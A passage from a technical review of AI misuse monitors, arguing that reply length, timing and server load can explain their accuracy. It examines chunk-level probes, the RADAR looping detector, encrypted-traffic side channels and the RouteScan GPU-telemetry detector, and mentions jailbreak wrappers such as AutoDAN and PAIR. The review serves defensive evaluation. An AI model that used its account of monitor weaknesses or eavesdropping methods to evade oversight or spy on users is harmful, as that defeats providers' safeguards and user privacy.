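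Their monitor is a small recurrent probe that scores every token and carries information forward from earlier ones. Because one false flag can interrupt a whole session, they set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. On the test data it flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions and 94.1% of harmful ones. The first alert in the 2,828 harmful sessions came at these points:

| First alert | Sessions | Share |
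|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 9.9% |
| Within the first harmful chunk | 1,586 | 56.1% |
| After the first harmful chunk | 795 | 28.1% |
| Never | 168 | 5.9% |

The 94.1% figure includes every session with an alert at any point. Only 66% had one by the end of the first harmful chunk, when a provider would still have the best chance to prevent harm. Longer sessions allow more time for a late alert that still counts as a success. Early alerts are also ambiguous, since they may be false alarms, signs of developing harm, or correct alerts on unlabeled harm.

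The monitor flagged 21.0% of the harmless chunks in harmful sessions, but only 0.80% of chunks in entirely harmless ones. Accumulation can't explain this difference, because both figures are rates per chunk. Alfano and colleagues inspected some of the flagged chunks in harmful sessions, and many appeared to contain harm that the labelling model had missed. The probe's memory of earlier turns could also have kept its score high after the harmful part ended.

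The false alarms in harmless sessions appear to cluster. The published rates imply an average of about 13 chunks per harmless session. If errors were independent at 0.80% per chunk, the monitor would flag about 10% of sessions of that length. It actually flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions, with roughly two flagged chunks in each on average. Some of the gap comes from differences in session length, because extra chunks in an already long session add less to its chance of being flagged.

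The researchers also compared probes trained with one label per session to probes trained with a label for each chunk. They measured performance by AUROC, restricted to false positive rates up to 10% and rescaled so that chance is still 0.5. In one matched pair, the session-trained probe was slightly better at identifying harmful sessions (0.958 against 0.947) but much worse at identifying harmful requests within them (0.641 against 0.900). Good performance on whole sessions is therefore weak evidence that a monitor responds to the harmful part.

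The thresholds also kept false alarms low on a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as 1.02 million tokens. The monitor flagged about 18 of them (0.56%). In sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, it raised fewer false alarms than two other probe designs, although wide error margins make small differences uncertain.

Detection of harmful chunks became less accurate as more tokens preceded them. Only 29 test sessions in that analysis had as many as 128,000 preceding tokens, and the researchers caution that the content of the chunks changed along with their position. Inserting the same harmful chunk at several points in the same session would separate the effect of position from that of content.

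### When length is part of the harm

For most misuse, a long reply is no more harmful than a short one with the same content. Runaway reasoning is an exception because the output's length is part of the damage. A model that keeps reconsidering or repeating itself until it reaches its token limit wastes computing power, and attackers can trigger this deliberately to slow a service. A detector for runaway reasoning can therefore legitimately use output length.

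In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built RADAR, a detector that sorts a model's reasoning into four states: direct answering, effective reflection, excessive reflection and persistent looping. (They are a different group from the Zhang group that studied encoded requests.) RADAR labels an output as looping only if it repeats itself and reaches the generation limit of about 16,000 tokens.

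RADAR's classifier uses three inputs: the trend in how much attention the model pays to the prompt, the similarity between its attention to words in the prompt and to the same words in its own output, and the logarithm of the number of tokens generated so far. Across five models, RADAR identified the correct state in an average of 89.8% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues recognised that the third input could be a shortcut, and offered three arguments that RADAR doesn't rely on length alone:

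1. Normal reasoning can also be long. Effective reflection averaged between 1,528 and 2,702 tokens, depending on the model.
2. Alerts come early. In successful attacks, the combined probability of the two harmful states reached 0.5 after an average of 61 to 997 tokens, depending on the attack. The average normal output, at 1,184 to 2,120 tokens, was longer than that on every model.
3. The attention measures develop differently in the four states, even at similar points in the output.

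The second argument is the most persuasive. After 75 tokens, every output still in progress has the same length, so length can't yet distinguish an output that will loop from a normal answer. However, the averages cover only successful attacks. A detector that also crossed 0.5 early on many normal outputs would produce the same figures, so evaluating the argument requires the false alarm rate at each point.

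The first argument is weaker, because outputs of 2,000 tokens are still far shorter than loops of 16,000. The researchers tested how well RADAR separated harmful from normal reasoning at the last checkpoint of each output. By then, a rule that flags anything over 8,000 tokens would catch every loop and might make few mistakes on normal outputs, but it would miss excessive reflection that ended before that length.

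Removing the token count from RADAR wouldn't remove all information about length, because the attention measures also contain some, as path length did in the jailbreak data. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt would receive half of it after 100 generated tokens and a tenth after 900.

RADAR may also respond to the attack prompt. The Recur attack tries to cause excessive reflection. When it failed on two of the models, RADAR still classified none of the outputs as normal. Zhang and colleagues argue that the internal signs of excessive reflection can appear without a loop, based on a third model where the attack also failed. Another possible explanation is that RADAR was detecting the prompts, since its training examples of excessive reflection came from the same attack.

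The study doesn't report a length-only baseline. At the last checkpoint, this baseline would show how much of RADAR's accuracy a token count could achieve alone, and adding the attention measures to it would show how much they improve on length. At an earlier fixed checkpoint, such as 512 generated tokens, all outputs still in progress have the same length, so the baseline would score exactly 0.5 on them. Any better performance by RADAR would have to come from something other than output length. Prompt length could still contribute, and would need its own baseline.

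Length is legitimate evidence here, so RADAR can use it, but it should do better than a simple token limit. Stopping every output at 4,096 tokens would save 75% of the tokens in a 16,384-token loop. Stopping at token 997, where RADAR on average flags the attack it takes longest to detect, would save 94%. A fair comparison would measure how many tokens each method saves when both interrupt the same share of normal outputs.

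## Timing-only classifiers on encrypted traffic

The detectors in the previous sections had access to the text or to the model's activations. An eavesdropper on an encrypted connection has neither, but can see when data arrives and how much. Privacy researchers have trained classifiers on only this information to predict the topic or type of a request. These classifiers don't predict misuse in general, but their results indicate how much a misuse detector could learn from timing and length alone.

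### What an observer can record

Encryption hides what a reply says but adds only a small constant to the length of each piece sent. Most chat services also stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. An internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can record the arrival time, size and direction of every packet. From these records, they can work out the time to first token, the gaps between packets, the total duration and roughly how long the reply is.

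Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, found that Claude 3 Opus sometimes sent several tokens in one packet. Each token had its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so the size of a packet revealed how many tokens it held. Using packet times alone, their classifier identified which of two prompts a user had sent with only 60% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 100% when they used packet sizes to work out the time per token. A provider that wants a timing baseline for its own detector can avoid having to infer token times from packets by logging the time of each token on the server.

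### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could pick out conversations about the legality of money laundering. They used a language model to write 100 phrasings of the question, such as "Is money laundering a crime?", and sent each phrasing 100 times to each of 28 models. As background, they sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. The target questions are about the law rather than how to break it, so the label marks a topic and not a harmful request.

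The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on packet sizes, the gaps between packets, or both, and tested them on 20 phrasings that were not in the training data. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the target topic. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of target conversations in the data, here 46%. These figures are therefore not comparable with AUROCs.

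The table gives the results of one classifier, a recurrent neural network, for six of the models and on average.

| Model | Timing only | Size only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 64.3% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 75.4% | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano (Microsoft) | 85.4% | 82.4% | 88.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.0% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4% | 76.3% | 83.1% |
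| Amazon Nova Lite | 67.7% | 70.5% | 71.2% |
| Mean of all 28 models | 71.1% | 89.4% | 90.4% |

Packet size was the stronger signal for most models, and adding timing raised the mean by only one point. Timing alone did much better than chance on average, and it beat size alone for seven models, including all three from Google. On Claude 3 Haiku, the two together did far better than either alone, perhaps because packet sizes show how many tokens each gap between packets covers.

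McDonald and Bar Or sent the target questions 100 times and the background questions once, so caching could have confounded the results by making only the replies to the target questions start sooner. To prevent this, they inserted extra spaces at random places in every question so that no two queries were identical. They also shuffled all the queries so that busy periods on the server affected both groups.

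The spaces would not stop a semantic cache from matching prompts, because it matches them by meaning instead of exact wording. Nearly all the target questions mean the same thing, so such a cache would speed up replies to them more than replies to the background questions. The study doesn't report whether any of the providers used one.

### Reply length in the Whisper Leak data

McDonald and Bar Or do not report how long the replies were or how well a length-only baseline would have done. Even the timing-only classifiers had information about length. For two of the three kinds of classifier, including the one in the table, the researchers padded shorter sequences with zeros to make all sequences the same length, and the zeros mark where each reply ended.

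The target replies were probably more alike in length than the background replies, because 100 phrasings of one question tend to get similar answers. A classifier could exploit this even if the two groups had the same average length. If every target reply had between 200 and 300 tokens, and so did 20% of the background replies, then labeling every reply in that range as money laundering would catch all 10,000 target conversations and wrongly flag about 2,340 others. The precision would be 81%, which is in the range of the better timing-only results.

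The results for Gemini 1.5 Flash also suggest that length played a part. The model sent about 55 tokens at a time, so a reply of 221 tokens would arrive in about four packets. That leaves few intervals to analyse, yet classification from timing alone reached 81.6%. Much of that performance probably came from the number of packets or the total duration.

Training the same classifiers on only the number of packets would show how much length contributed. Researchers can also make all the replies equally long. Carlini and Nasr did this in some tests by requesting only 150 tokens of output. In tests on the ChatGPT website, they used the first 400 packets of each reply and discarded any reply with fewer. Classifiers using both packet times and sizes still distinguished medical from programming questions with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o, where guessing would get 50%.

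When a study discards short replies, its result applies only to the replies that remain. Keeping only jailbreak conversations that reach six turns has the same drawback. In misuse data, a 400-packet minimum would remove nearly every refusal. This would help test whether timing reveals anything besides refusal, but it wouldn't measure how well timing works on all traffic.

### What 100% precision means for a rare topic

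McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how the classifiers would perform if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on the target topic. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected 100% precision while detecting up to 20% of the target conversations. This matters for misuse detection because harmful requests are also rare in ordinary traffic.

The estimate depends on very few errors. The published figures fit a test set with about 2,343 background questions. A single false alarm among them corresponds to 4.27 in 10,000, so a classifier that catches half of the target conversations would have a projected precision of

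0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) = 10.5%

The paper reports a projected precision of 100% for four models, which means that the classifier made no false alarms on roughly 2,300 questions. That result is compatible with a true false alarm rate as high as 0.13%. At that rate, a classifier that catches 20% of target conversations would have a precision of about 1.5%. The researchers caution that their projections depend on the test data and that real traffic may differ.

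All of these results predate the defences that several providers added in 2025. Microsoft's blog post about the same research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), describes how OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random text of varying length to each streamed piece. In a test on GPT-4o mini, this lowered the AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9%. The added text disguises the size of individual tokens but leaves the timing and approximate length of the reply visible. Microsoft nevertheless considers the remaining risk on its own service too small to be a practical threat.

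### Model identity and prompt category

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of traffic features on two tasks. In one, a classifier identified which of ten open models had written a reply. In the other, it identified which of six categories the prompt came from: summarisation, code, mathematics, logic, technical explanation or adversarial requests. The data contains 60 prompts, ten per category, each sent 100 times to every model. The researchers always tested on prompts that were not in the training data.

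| Features used | Model identity (chance 10%) | Prompt category (chance 16.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.7% | 67.4% |
| Bursts | 94.2% | not tested separately |
| Packet size | 87.8% | 49.1% |
| Timing | 66.5% | 55.4% |
| Rate | 47.8% | 42.2% |
| Order of packets | 48.0% | 36.6% |
| Volume | 30.2% | 37.1% |

A burst is an unbroken run of packets in one direction. The two columns use different feature sets. For model identity, "all" means 168 features of the whole exchange, and the volume row also includes direction. For prompt category, "all" means 22 features of the reply. The paper reports 76.7% for prompt category in its abstract but 67.4% in its detailed results.

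The high accuracies are for identifying the model, which has little to do with misuse. Servers split their replies into packets differently, so a classifier can recognise the server without using any information about the request. Timing was the strongest single group of features for predicting prompt category. It did much better than volume, which is close to a length-only baseline, so timing seems to carry information beyond the amount of text. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the timing group had eight features and the volume group had two.

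Pouryousef and colleagues also found that prompt length was a confound. The median encrypted request was 1,388 bytes for summarisation and 77.5 bytes for mathematics. A classifier using only traffic from the user to the model could identify the category 51.7% of the time, even though that traffic contains nothing about the reply. The researchers therefore based their main result on reply traffic alone. This prevents a classifier from measuring the request directly, but a long prompt can still affect the length of the reply or delay its start.

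Adversarial requests are the category closest to misuse. If the paper numbers its categories in the order it lists them, the classifiers caught 71.2% of these requests, and 66.4% of the requests they labelled adversarial were adversarial. Those figures imply that the classifiers also flagged about 7% of the other prompts. If one request in 1,000 were adversarial, only about 1% of the flagged requests would be adversarial. Ten prompts are also too few to represent the category, and the classifiers may have been detecting short refusals.

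### Building a timing baseline in steps

A misuse detector needs a baseline that includes everything timing could reveal, because a weak baseline makes the detector look better than it is. The researcher can build one as a ladder, adding one kind of information at each step and keeping everything from the steps before:

| Step | Information added | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of tokens in the reply | Refusals and other differences in length |
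| 2 | Total duration | Average speed, which depends partly on server load |
| 3 | Time to first token | Prompt length, queues, caching and input filters |
| 4 | Every gap between tokens | Pauses, changes of speed and predictable text |
| 5 | The detector's own features or score | Anything the detector measures beyond timing |

The first step is a length-only baseline, and the next three add timing. Total duration often adds little information beyond the token count. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the length of Gemma 2 9B's explanation to infer how the model had classified a text. When they estimated length from the total response time instead of counting tokens, their average success rate fell by only 3.5 percentage points, to 75.8%. They measured this on their own machine; on a busy commercial server, duration also depends on the load.

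Time to first token adds information about prompt length, since prefill takes longer for longer prompts, as Yan and Zhang note. An improvement at step 3 may therefore come from prompt length. Adding the prompt's token count to step 1 would show whether it does.

All five steps should use the same kind of classifier, train-test split, and tuning effort. Whisper Leak reports that on packet sizes from Llama 4 Scout, the recurrent network scored 70.0% and a BERT-based classifier scored 97.3%. If a researcher had used the recurrent network for the baseline and the BERT-based classifier for the detector, the detector would have appeared to add 27 points with no new information.

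Pouryousef and colleagues compared their 168 features with a simpler set of 35 that summarised timing and packet sizes. Accuracy in identifying one of 20 models was 48.8% with the smaller set and 92.2% with the larger. Step 4 should therefore include the full sequence of gaps rather than only a few averages.

If the detector is a finished product, such as a guard model that the researcher can't retrain, its score can be the added input at step 5. Comparing steps 4 and 5 then shows how much the score improves a prediction that already uses timing.

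### Keeping load and caching separate from the label

Differences in server load can make a timing classifier perfectly accurate. Suppose a researcher sends all the harmful requests in the morning, when the gaps between tokens average 20 milliseconds, and all the benign ones in the afternoon, when they average 40. If every reply has 200 tokens and the first always takes half a second, replies finish in about 4.5 seconds in the morning and 8.5 seconds in the afternoon. Total duration would then separate the two groups perfectly, even though the replies are all the same length.

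Sending the requests in random order breaks the link between server load and label. The researcher can check this by sending a fixed harmless prompt at regular intervals and recording how quickly the server responds. A classifier that predicts each request's label from only the most recent of these response times should have an AUROC of about 0.5. If it does better, the load still differs between requests with different labels.

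Zhang and colleagues used similar measurements in *Time Will Tell* to correct for load on GPT-4o. They sent requests every minute and took the median of the last five results for the time to first token and the time per token. Over five days, this was the most successful of the three methods they tried. Its success rate was about 6% higher on the fifth day, but it had little advantage when the load was steady.

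If a harmful test set is popular, or the researcher has already run it several times, the server may have cached its work on those prompts. Harmful and benign prompts should therefore have the same number of previous runs, and each copy of a prompt should begin with different text so that the server can't reuse an earlier prefill. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the effect of caching on the first token's delay depends on model size, prompt length, load and hardware, so an effect that is undetectable on one server may be obvious on another.

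Even with random order, the researcher needs test data from a different day and, if possible, a different server to learn whether the result will last. Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers on the first day and tested them for a month. The classifiers for two Claude models kept working, the one for GPT-4 Turbo gradually got worse, and the one for GPT-3.5 suddenly fell to chance. They suspected that OpenAI had changed how it ran GPT-3.5. A baseline trained on old timing data could look weak only because the service has changed.

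Changes in how people use a model can have a similar effect. In Pouryousef and colleagues' data, rewording the prompts without changing their meaning lowered the accuracy of model identification from 93.2% to 69.5%. Evaluators should test the baseline and the detector under the same change of day, server or wording, because a detector that uses content may lose less accuracy than one that uses timing, and that difference would be informative.

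### Reading the result

These invented AUROCs show the first four steps and then two different detectors added at step 5:

| Information available | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token count | 0.84 |
| Plus total duration | 0.85 |
| Plus time to first token | 0.91 |
| Plus every gap | 0.93 |
| Plus detector A | 0.93 |
| Plus detector B | 0.97 |

Of the timing features, time to first token improves classification the most. The researcher should first check whether the harmful prompts were longer than the benign ones, came from a cache, or went through a filter that the benign ones did not.

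Detector A adds no information beyond timing in this test, so the test provides no evidence that the detector uses anything else. It could still be using content that correlates with timing in this dataset. For example, if the model refuses nearly every harmful request, a detector that correctly identifies harmful requests and a timer that detects refusals will flag almost the same conversations. A new test set in which the model answers more of the harmful requests could distinguish the two.

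Detector B adds 0.04, which suggests that it uses information beyond timing. A small dataset could produce that difference by chance, so the researcher should compute its uncertainty on the same test examples. The extra information could also be the topic, writing style or source of the prompts rather than anything about harm.

### Timing that depends on content

A strong timing baseline doesn't prove that length was the only clue, because some servers generate predictable text faster. These servers use speculative decoding. In each round, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The server keeps the draft up to the first token the large model rejects, so it usually keeps more tokens per round when the text is predictable. If each round takes 50 milliseconds, a 200-token reply takes 10 seconds at one token per round but 2.5 seconds at four.

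Carlini and Nasr tested for this kind of effect in successive versions of GPT-4. They compared easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, with harder ones, such as writing a program to check whether a number is prime. They timed only the first 100 tokens, and every reply was longer than that, so reply length could not explain a difference. The June 2023 version was equally fast on both. Later preview versions were about 10% faster on the easy requests than on the harder ones, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast. The researchers could not tell which technique OpenAI was using. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that timing can depend on content even when length is fixed.

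Gaps between packets can be a much weaker clue than packet sizes. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) ran a model with speculative decoding on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles away and tried to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. Each packet held the tokens from one round of decoding, so its size showed how much of the draft the model had accepted. The researchers identified the question from packet sizes 77.6% of the time. To test timing, they changed the server to send each token separately, and they identified the question from the gaps only 14.4% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing.

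When Wei and colleagues simulated a busy server, accuracy from timing dropped to 6.4%. Accuracy from packet sizes stayed the same because the simulation changed only the times. All of these figures come from the least random reply setting. At the most random setting, the classifiers identified 24.0% of the questions from packet sizes and 4.8% from timing, even without the simulated load. They had also trained on the same 50 questions they were tested on. In tests on three other systems with reworded questions, classifiers identified at most 40% from packet patterns.

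In misuse detection, refusals are the most obvious example of text that a small model could predict. Stock refusals reuse the same few phrases, so speculative decoding would probably produce them quickly. The gaps between tokens could reveal a refusal even among replies of equal length. A provider can test this by turning off speculative decoding on a test server and repeating the ladder. If most of the improvement from step 3 to step 4 disappears, it probably came from how predictable the text was.

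### A timing signal that failed to beat its baseline

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, reported that a timing signal did not outperform a simpler alternative. They studied servers where customers rent separate graphics processors (GPUs) but share the computer's main memory. The attacker's program repeatedly reads its own part of that memory and times each read. These reads slow down slightly while a language model on another GPU is writing to the shared memory, so the length of the slow period shows how long the model took to generate its reply.

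The attacker's estimate of reply length from this signal had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true length when the researchers set the length of each reply, and between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model decided when to stop, up to a limit of 256 tokens. These figures depend on the attacker knowing where each reply begins and ends. On the three larger models, the attacker could determine this in only six of nine trials.

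Song and colleagues tested whether their timing method could sort replies into short, medium and long better than a utilisation baseline, a coarse measure of how busy the system was. The method beat the baseline on Llama 3.1 8B but only tied with it on most of the models, so it failed the criterion for superiority they had set before the test. They concluded that the signal carries reply length, but they do not claim that it does so better than a simpler measure of activity. Without the baseline, the correlation of 0.99 could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the more elaborate method was necessary.

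The study also shows why test data should come from a later time than the training data. In an experiment on detecting when a model was active, the attacker's normal read time drifted over several minutes. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on active and idle periods, was 0.956 when training and test periods alternated, but 0.885 when the researchers trained on the first ten requests and tested on the last ten. In a separate controlled experiment, comparing measurements from different times gave an AUROC of only 0.67, while measuring the two conditions back to back removed the effect of the drift.

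Song and colleagues also used response time alone to guess whether a model had refused a request. For a small Qwen model, the balanced accuracy was 0.955 on 44 prompts. For a larger Qwen model, it was 0.65 and 0.82 in two trials, and in a third the attacker could not tell refusals from other replies. The method failed completely on Mistral 7B, which refused only 2 of the 22 prompts it was supposed to refuse and took about as long on those prompts as on ordinary ones. A detector that flags harmful requests from GPU records could fail similarly if it relies on refusals being short.

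## Detecting harmful requests from hardware and usage records

*ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that flags harmful requests from GPU records without reading any text. It takes its measurements before the reply begins, so unlike the response timer that failed on Mistral 7B, it doesn't depend on refusals being short. It is meant for a regulator auditing a cloud provider that doesn't want to hand over its customers' conversations. The provider would export only summary hardware measurements, and the regulator would run the detector on those. RouteScan classifies only the request and doesn't predict whether the model will comply.

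### How thread counts reveal the routing

RouteScan works only on mixture-of-experts models. In an ordinary model, each layer processes every token with the same block of weights. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that block with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. OLMoE, a small open model, has 16 such layers, each with 64 experts, and the router picks 8 per token. The choice depends on the model's internal representation of the token, so prompts on different subjects tend to use different experts.

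During prefill, the router assigns each expert a batch of prompt tokens, and the size of that batch is the expert's load. A GPU starts more threads (small units of parallel work) for a larger batch. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, studied this as a way to spy on users and found a perfect correlation between an expert's thread count and its load. Lv and colleagues confirmed the linear relationship on 4,923 expert calls in OLMoE. Thread counts therefore show how many tokens each expert processed, but not which ones.

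Suppose a layer has eight experts and routes each token to two of them. A five-token prompt might produce loads of 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. These loads add up to 10, the number of tokens times the number of experts per token, so anyone with the raw thread counts can work out the exact length of the prompt.

The pattern of loads also depends on what the prompt is about. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Ding and colleagues found that 353 of 1,664 experts had significantly different loads for prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, compared with only 85 for liver cancer and colon cancer. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) used the full list of experts chosen for each token to reconstruct 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. RouteScan receives much less information, only a total for each expert, but it could plausibly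 detect something about content.

### Three protections against length

RouteScan measures only prefill, so it can't measure the reply, but the length of the prompt can still affect its results. The same is true of probes that read activations at the last token of the prompt.

To reduce that exposure, Lv and colleagues divide each expert's load by the total for its layer. The loads in the example become shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A prompt twice as long that used the experts in the same proportions would have loads of 8, 6, 4 and 2 but the same shares.

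They also made the benign prompts from the harmful ones by replacing only the harmful words with safe alternatives. "Write a guide to building a bomb" might become "Write a guide to building a birdhouse". This should keep the two groups much closer in length than prompts from unrelated collections. Both versions of a prompt always go in the same set, either training or test, which prevents the fault that led Zhang's group to withdraw its probe result.

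The researchers tested the detector on four models and two kinds of GPU. Each time they held out one collection of harmful prompts, with its benign counterparts, and trained on the others. These are the lowest and highest results across the eight combinations of model and GPU:

| Held-out collection | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.964–0.999 | 92.5%–98.5% |
| HarmBench | 0.981–0.993 | 88.8%–94.5% |
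| StrongREJECT | 0.967–0.986 | 89.8%–95.5% |
| CatHarmfulQA | 0.919–0.982 | 84.6%–92.5% |

The AUROC was above 0.91 in all 32 tests. Lv and colleagues do not report how many tokens the harmful and benign prompts contained, or how well a length-only baseline would have done.

### How prompt length can still affect the score

Besides the shares, RouteScan uses four summary statistics for each layer. One is coverage, the fraction of experts that received at least one token. In the example, four of the eight experts did, so coverage is 50%. The other three describe how evenly the layer spread its load and how this compares with coverage.

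Coverage rises with prompt length even if the router ignores content completely. Suppose it picks K of E experts at random for each token. A particular expert misses one token with probability 1 − K/E and misses all T tokens with probability (1 − K/E)^T, so:

expected coverage = 1 − (1 − K/E)^T

With OLMoE's 64 experts and 8 choices per token, the formula gives:

| Tokens in the prompt | Expected coverage |
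|---|---|
| 5 | 49% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 15 | 87% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 40 | 99.5% |

These figures illustrate how the statistic behaves and are not measurements of RouteScan's data. For short prompts, coverage would be very sensitive to prompt length. If selections in the 16 layers were independent, average coverage would typically vary by about one percentage point between 10-token prompts, while an eleventh token would raise it by more than three points.

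Real coverage probably depends less on length. Chat servers usually add the same template text to every prompt, and this text already reaches many experts. With 20 template tokens, the formula gives 98.2% coverage for a 10-token request and 99.5% for a 20-token one. Related tokens also tend to share experts, so coverage would rise more slowly than under random routing.

Template text could still let length affect the normalised shares. The template's 20 tokens make up two-thirds of the input when the request has 10 tokens, but only half when it has 20. An expert that mostly handles template tokens would therefore get a smaller share of the load as requests grew longer. RouteScan's final classifier, a logistic regression, could use that falling share directly.

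The same uncertainty affects other work on normalised loads. In *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Avinash (2026) used normalised loads to sort 80 prompts into code, maths, stories and factual questions with 92.5% accuracy. Avinash considers the normalised comparison robust to prompt length, and tested it against simulated random routing. The simulations show that the routing has real structure, but a classifier given only token counts would test more directly whether length explains the accuracy.

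How much length could affect RouteScan's score depends on how closely the paired prompts match in length. Replacing one word with another keeps the word count about the same but can change the token count, since the name of a toxin may take several tokens and an everyday substitute only one. On JailbreakBench's matched requests, character count alone had an AUROC of 0.654. A length effect of that size could contribute to RouteScan's AUROC of above 0.91 but couldn't produce it alone, so most of the performance on these pairs probably comes from something else.

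Some of the result could come from the editing. Lv and colleagues changed words in the benign prompts but not in the harmful ones, and a sentence with a substituted word can read oddly. Holding out a collection would not reveal this problem, because the benign prompts in every collection were edited the same way. A fairer comparison would edit both groups, for instance by also replacing some harmful words with other harmful words.

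### Jailbreak prompts compared with plain benign prompts

In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues tested whether RouteScan could detect harmful requests in unfamiliar jailbreak wrappers. They trained it on plain harmful prompts, jailbreak prompts from the automated method AutoDAN, and benign counterparts without a wrapper. They then tested it on jailbreak prompts from AutoDAN and from two methods absent from the training data, PAIR and CodeChameleon, again using plain benign prompts as the comparison.

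| Jailbreak method | In the training data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Yes | 0.9999–1.0000 |
| CodeChameleon | No | 0.971–1.000 |
| PAIR | No | 0.954–1.000 |

The wrappers lengthened only the harmful prompts, so the word-replacement pairs no longer controlled for length. In *JailbreakRadar* (2024), a comparison of jailbreak methods, plain forbidden questions averaged 14.78 tokens and AutoDAN prompts more than 300. If RouteScan's prompts were similar in length, token count alone could separate AutoDAN prompts from plain benign ones almost perfectly.

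RouteScan's AUROC was lowest on PAIR, whose prompts were relatively short in that comparison. This result is consistent with a detector that relies partly on length, but the training data alone could explain it, because RouteScan was trained on AutoDAN and not on PAIR.

Benign prompts in ordinary use are often long too. *Do Anything Now* (2023) found that jailbreak prompts shared online averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as many as regular prompts. The regular prompts therefore averaged about 370 tokens, far more than a plain test question. A detector that had learned to associate long prompts with harm would wrongly flag many of these benign prompts.

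Wrapping the benign prompts in the same templates, as Luo and colleagues did in their study of attention patterns, would remove most of the length difference. It would also prevent RouteScan from scoring well just by detecting the templates' wording.

### When predictions fail on new scenarios

Lv and colleagues used stronger controls to test whether the hardware records expose private information. They turned synthetic clinical notes into medical prompts and trained probes to predict facts about the patient from the thread counts. In one experiment, they divided the prompts at random into training and test sets. In another, they held out whole scenarios, so the training data contained no prompts about the kinds of situations in the test set.

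| Attribute | AUROC, random split | AUROC, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Acute or recent illness | 0.710 | 0.429 |
| High severity | 0.765 | 0.448 |
| Related to cancer | 0.725 | 0.746 |

With a random split, all three attributes looked moderately predictable, but on new scenarios, predictions of the first two fell below chance. The probes had apparently learned which scenarios usually involved acute or severe illness, which didn't help with scenarios they hadn't seen.

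A simple baseline that predicted each attribute from the scenario alone pointed to the same problem. For acute illness, the baseline had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.880, compared with 0.845 for the probe. For high severity, both scored 0.800, below the 0.826 from labelling every patient as severe. The scenario did not predict cancer in this way, and the cancer probe kept its performance on new scenarios.

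If most prompts written from one jailbreak template are harmful, a random split into training and test data lets a detector score well by recognising the template. The same can happen with prompts that share a role-play story or a type of task. Holding out all the prompts from one of these groups tests whether the detector has learned anything more general. It won't remove a difference that runs through the whole dataset, such as every harmful prompt being longer.

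Attempts to reconstruct text from the same thread counts were less successful, recovering none of the names, dates or other exact details that the researchers checked. This supports their claim that the records expose less than the prompts themselves, although an attacker with better methods might recover more.

### The same attack with and without telemetry

*When Routing Reveals Membership* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) shows how to measure what routing records add to simpler information. The study examines whether an attacker could use router telemetry to tell if a document was in a model's fine-tuning data. The telemetry came from the software and recorded the average weight the router gave each expert.

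They ran the same attack twice:

1. They fine-tuned four copies of a model on separate sets of documents, and set aside similar documents that the copies never saw.
2. For each document, they collected signals from the model's output, such as how probable it found each token. These signals also included the number of tokens in the document.
3. They trained a classifier on three of the copies to recognise fine-tuning documents, and tested it on the fourth.
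4. They repeated the training and testing with router telemetry added to the inputs, and kept everything else the same.

They did this for three models and three kinds of document. The main measure was recall on the fine-tuning documents, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the others. Telemetry raised it in all nine combinations, by between 2.7 and 9.4 percentage points. These are three of the results:

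| Model and documents | Recall without telemetry | Recall with telemetry | AUROC without | AUROC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-MoE, GitHub | 67.3% | 76.6% | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| OLMoE, arXiv | 86.9% | 95.3% | 0.991 | 0.997 |
| OLMoE, Wikipedia | 93.9% | 96.6% | 0.998 | 0.999 |

The classifier already had the token count before the researchers added telemetry, so document length probably doesn't explain the improvement. AUROC can be a poor measure of added information when the baseline is already strong. In the table, AUROC on the arXiv papers rose by only 0.006, while recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by more than eight points.

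Tan and colleagues separately tested whether classifiers could predict the labels from the documents alone, without any information from the language models. Four text-only classifiers trained on each of 12 datasets had AUROCs between 0.482 and 0.533, close to chance. A similar check on RouteScan's prompts would show how well a word count or a list of words could separate harmful prompts from benign ones.

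The equivalent experiment for RouteScan would train a classifier on the prompt's token count, then add the thread counts. This matches the last step of the timing ladder, with prompt length in place of reply timing.

### Counts in usage records

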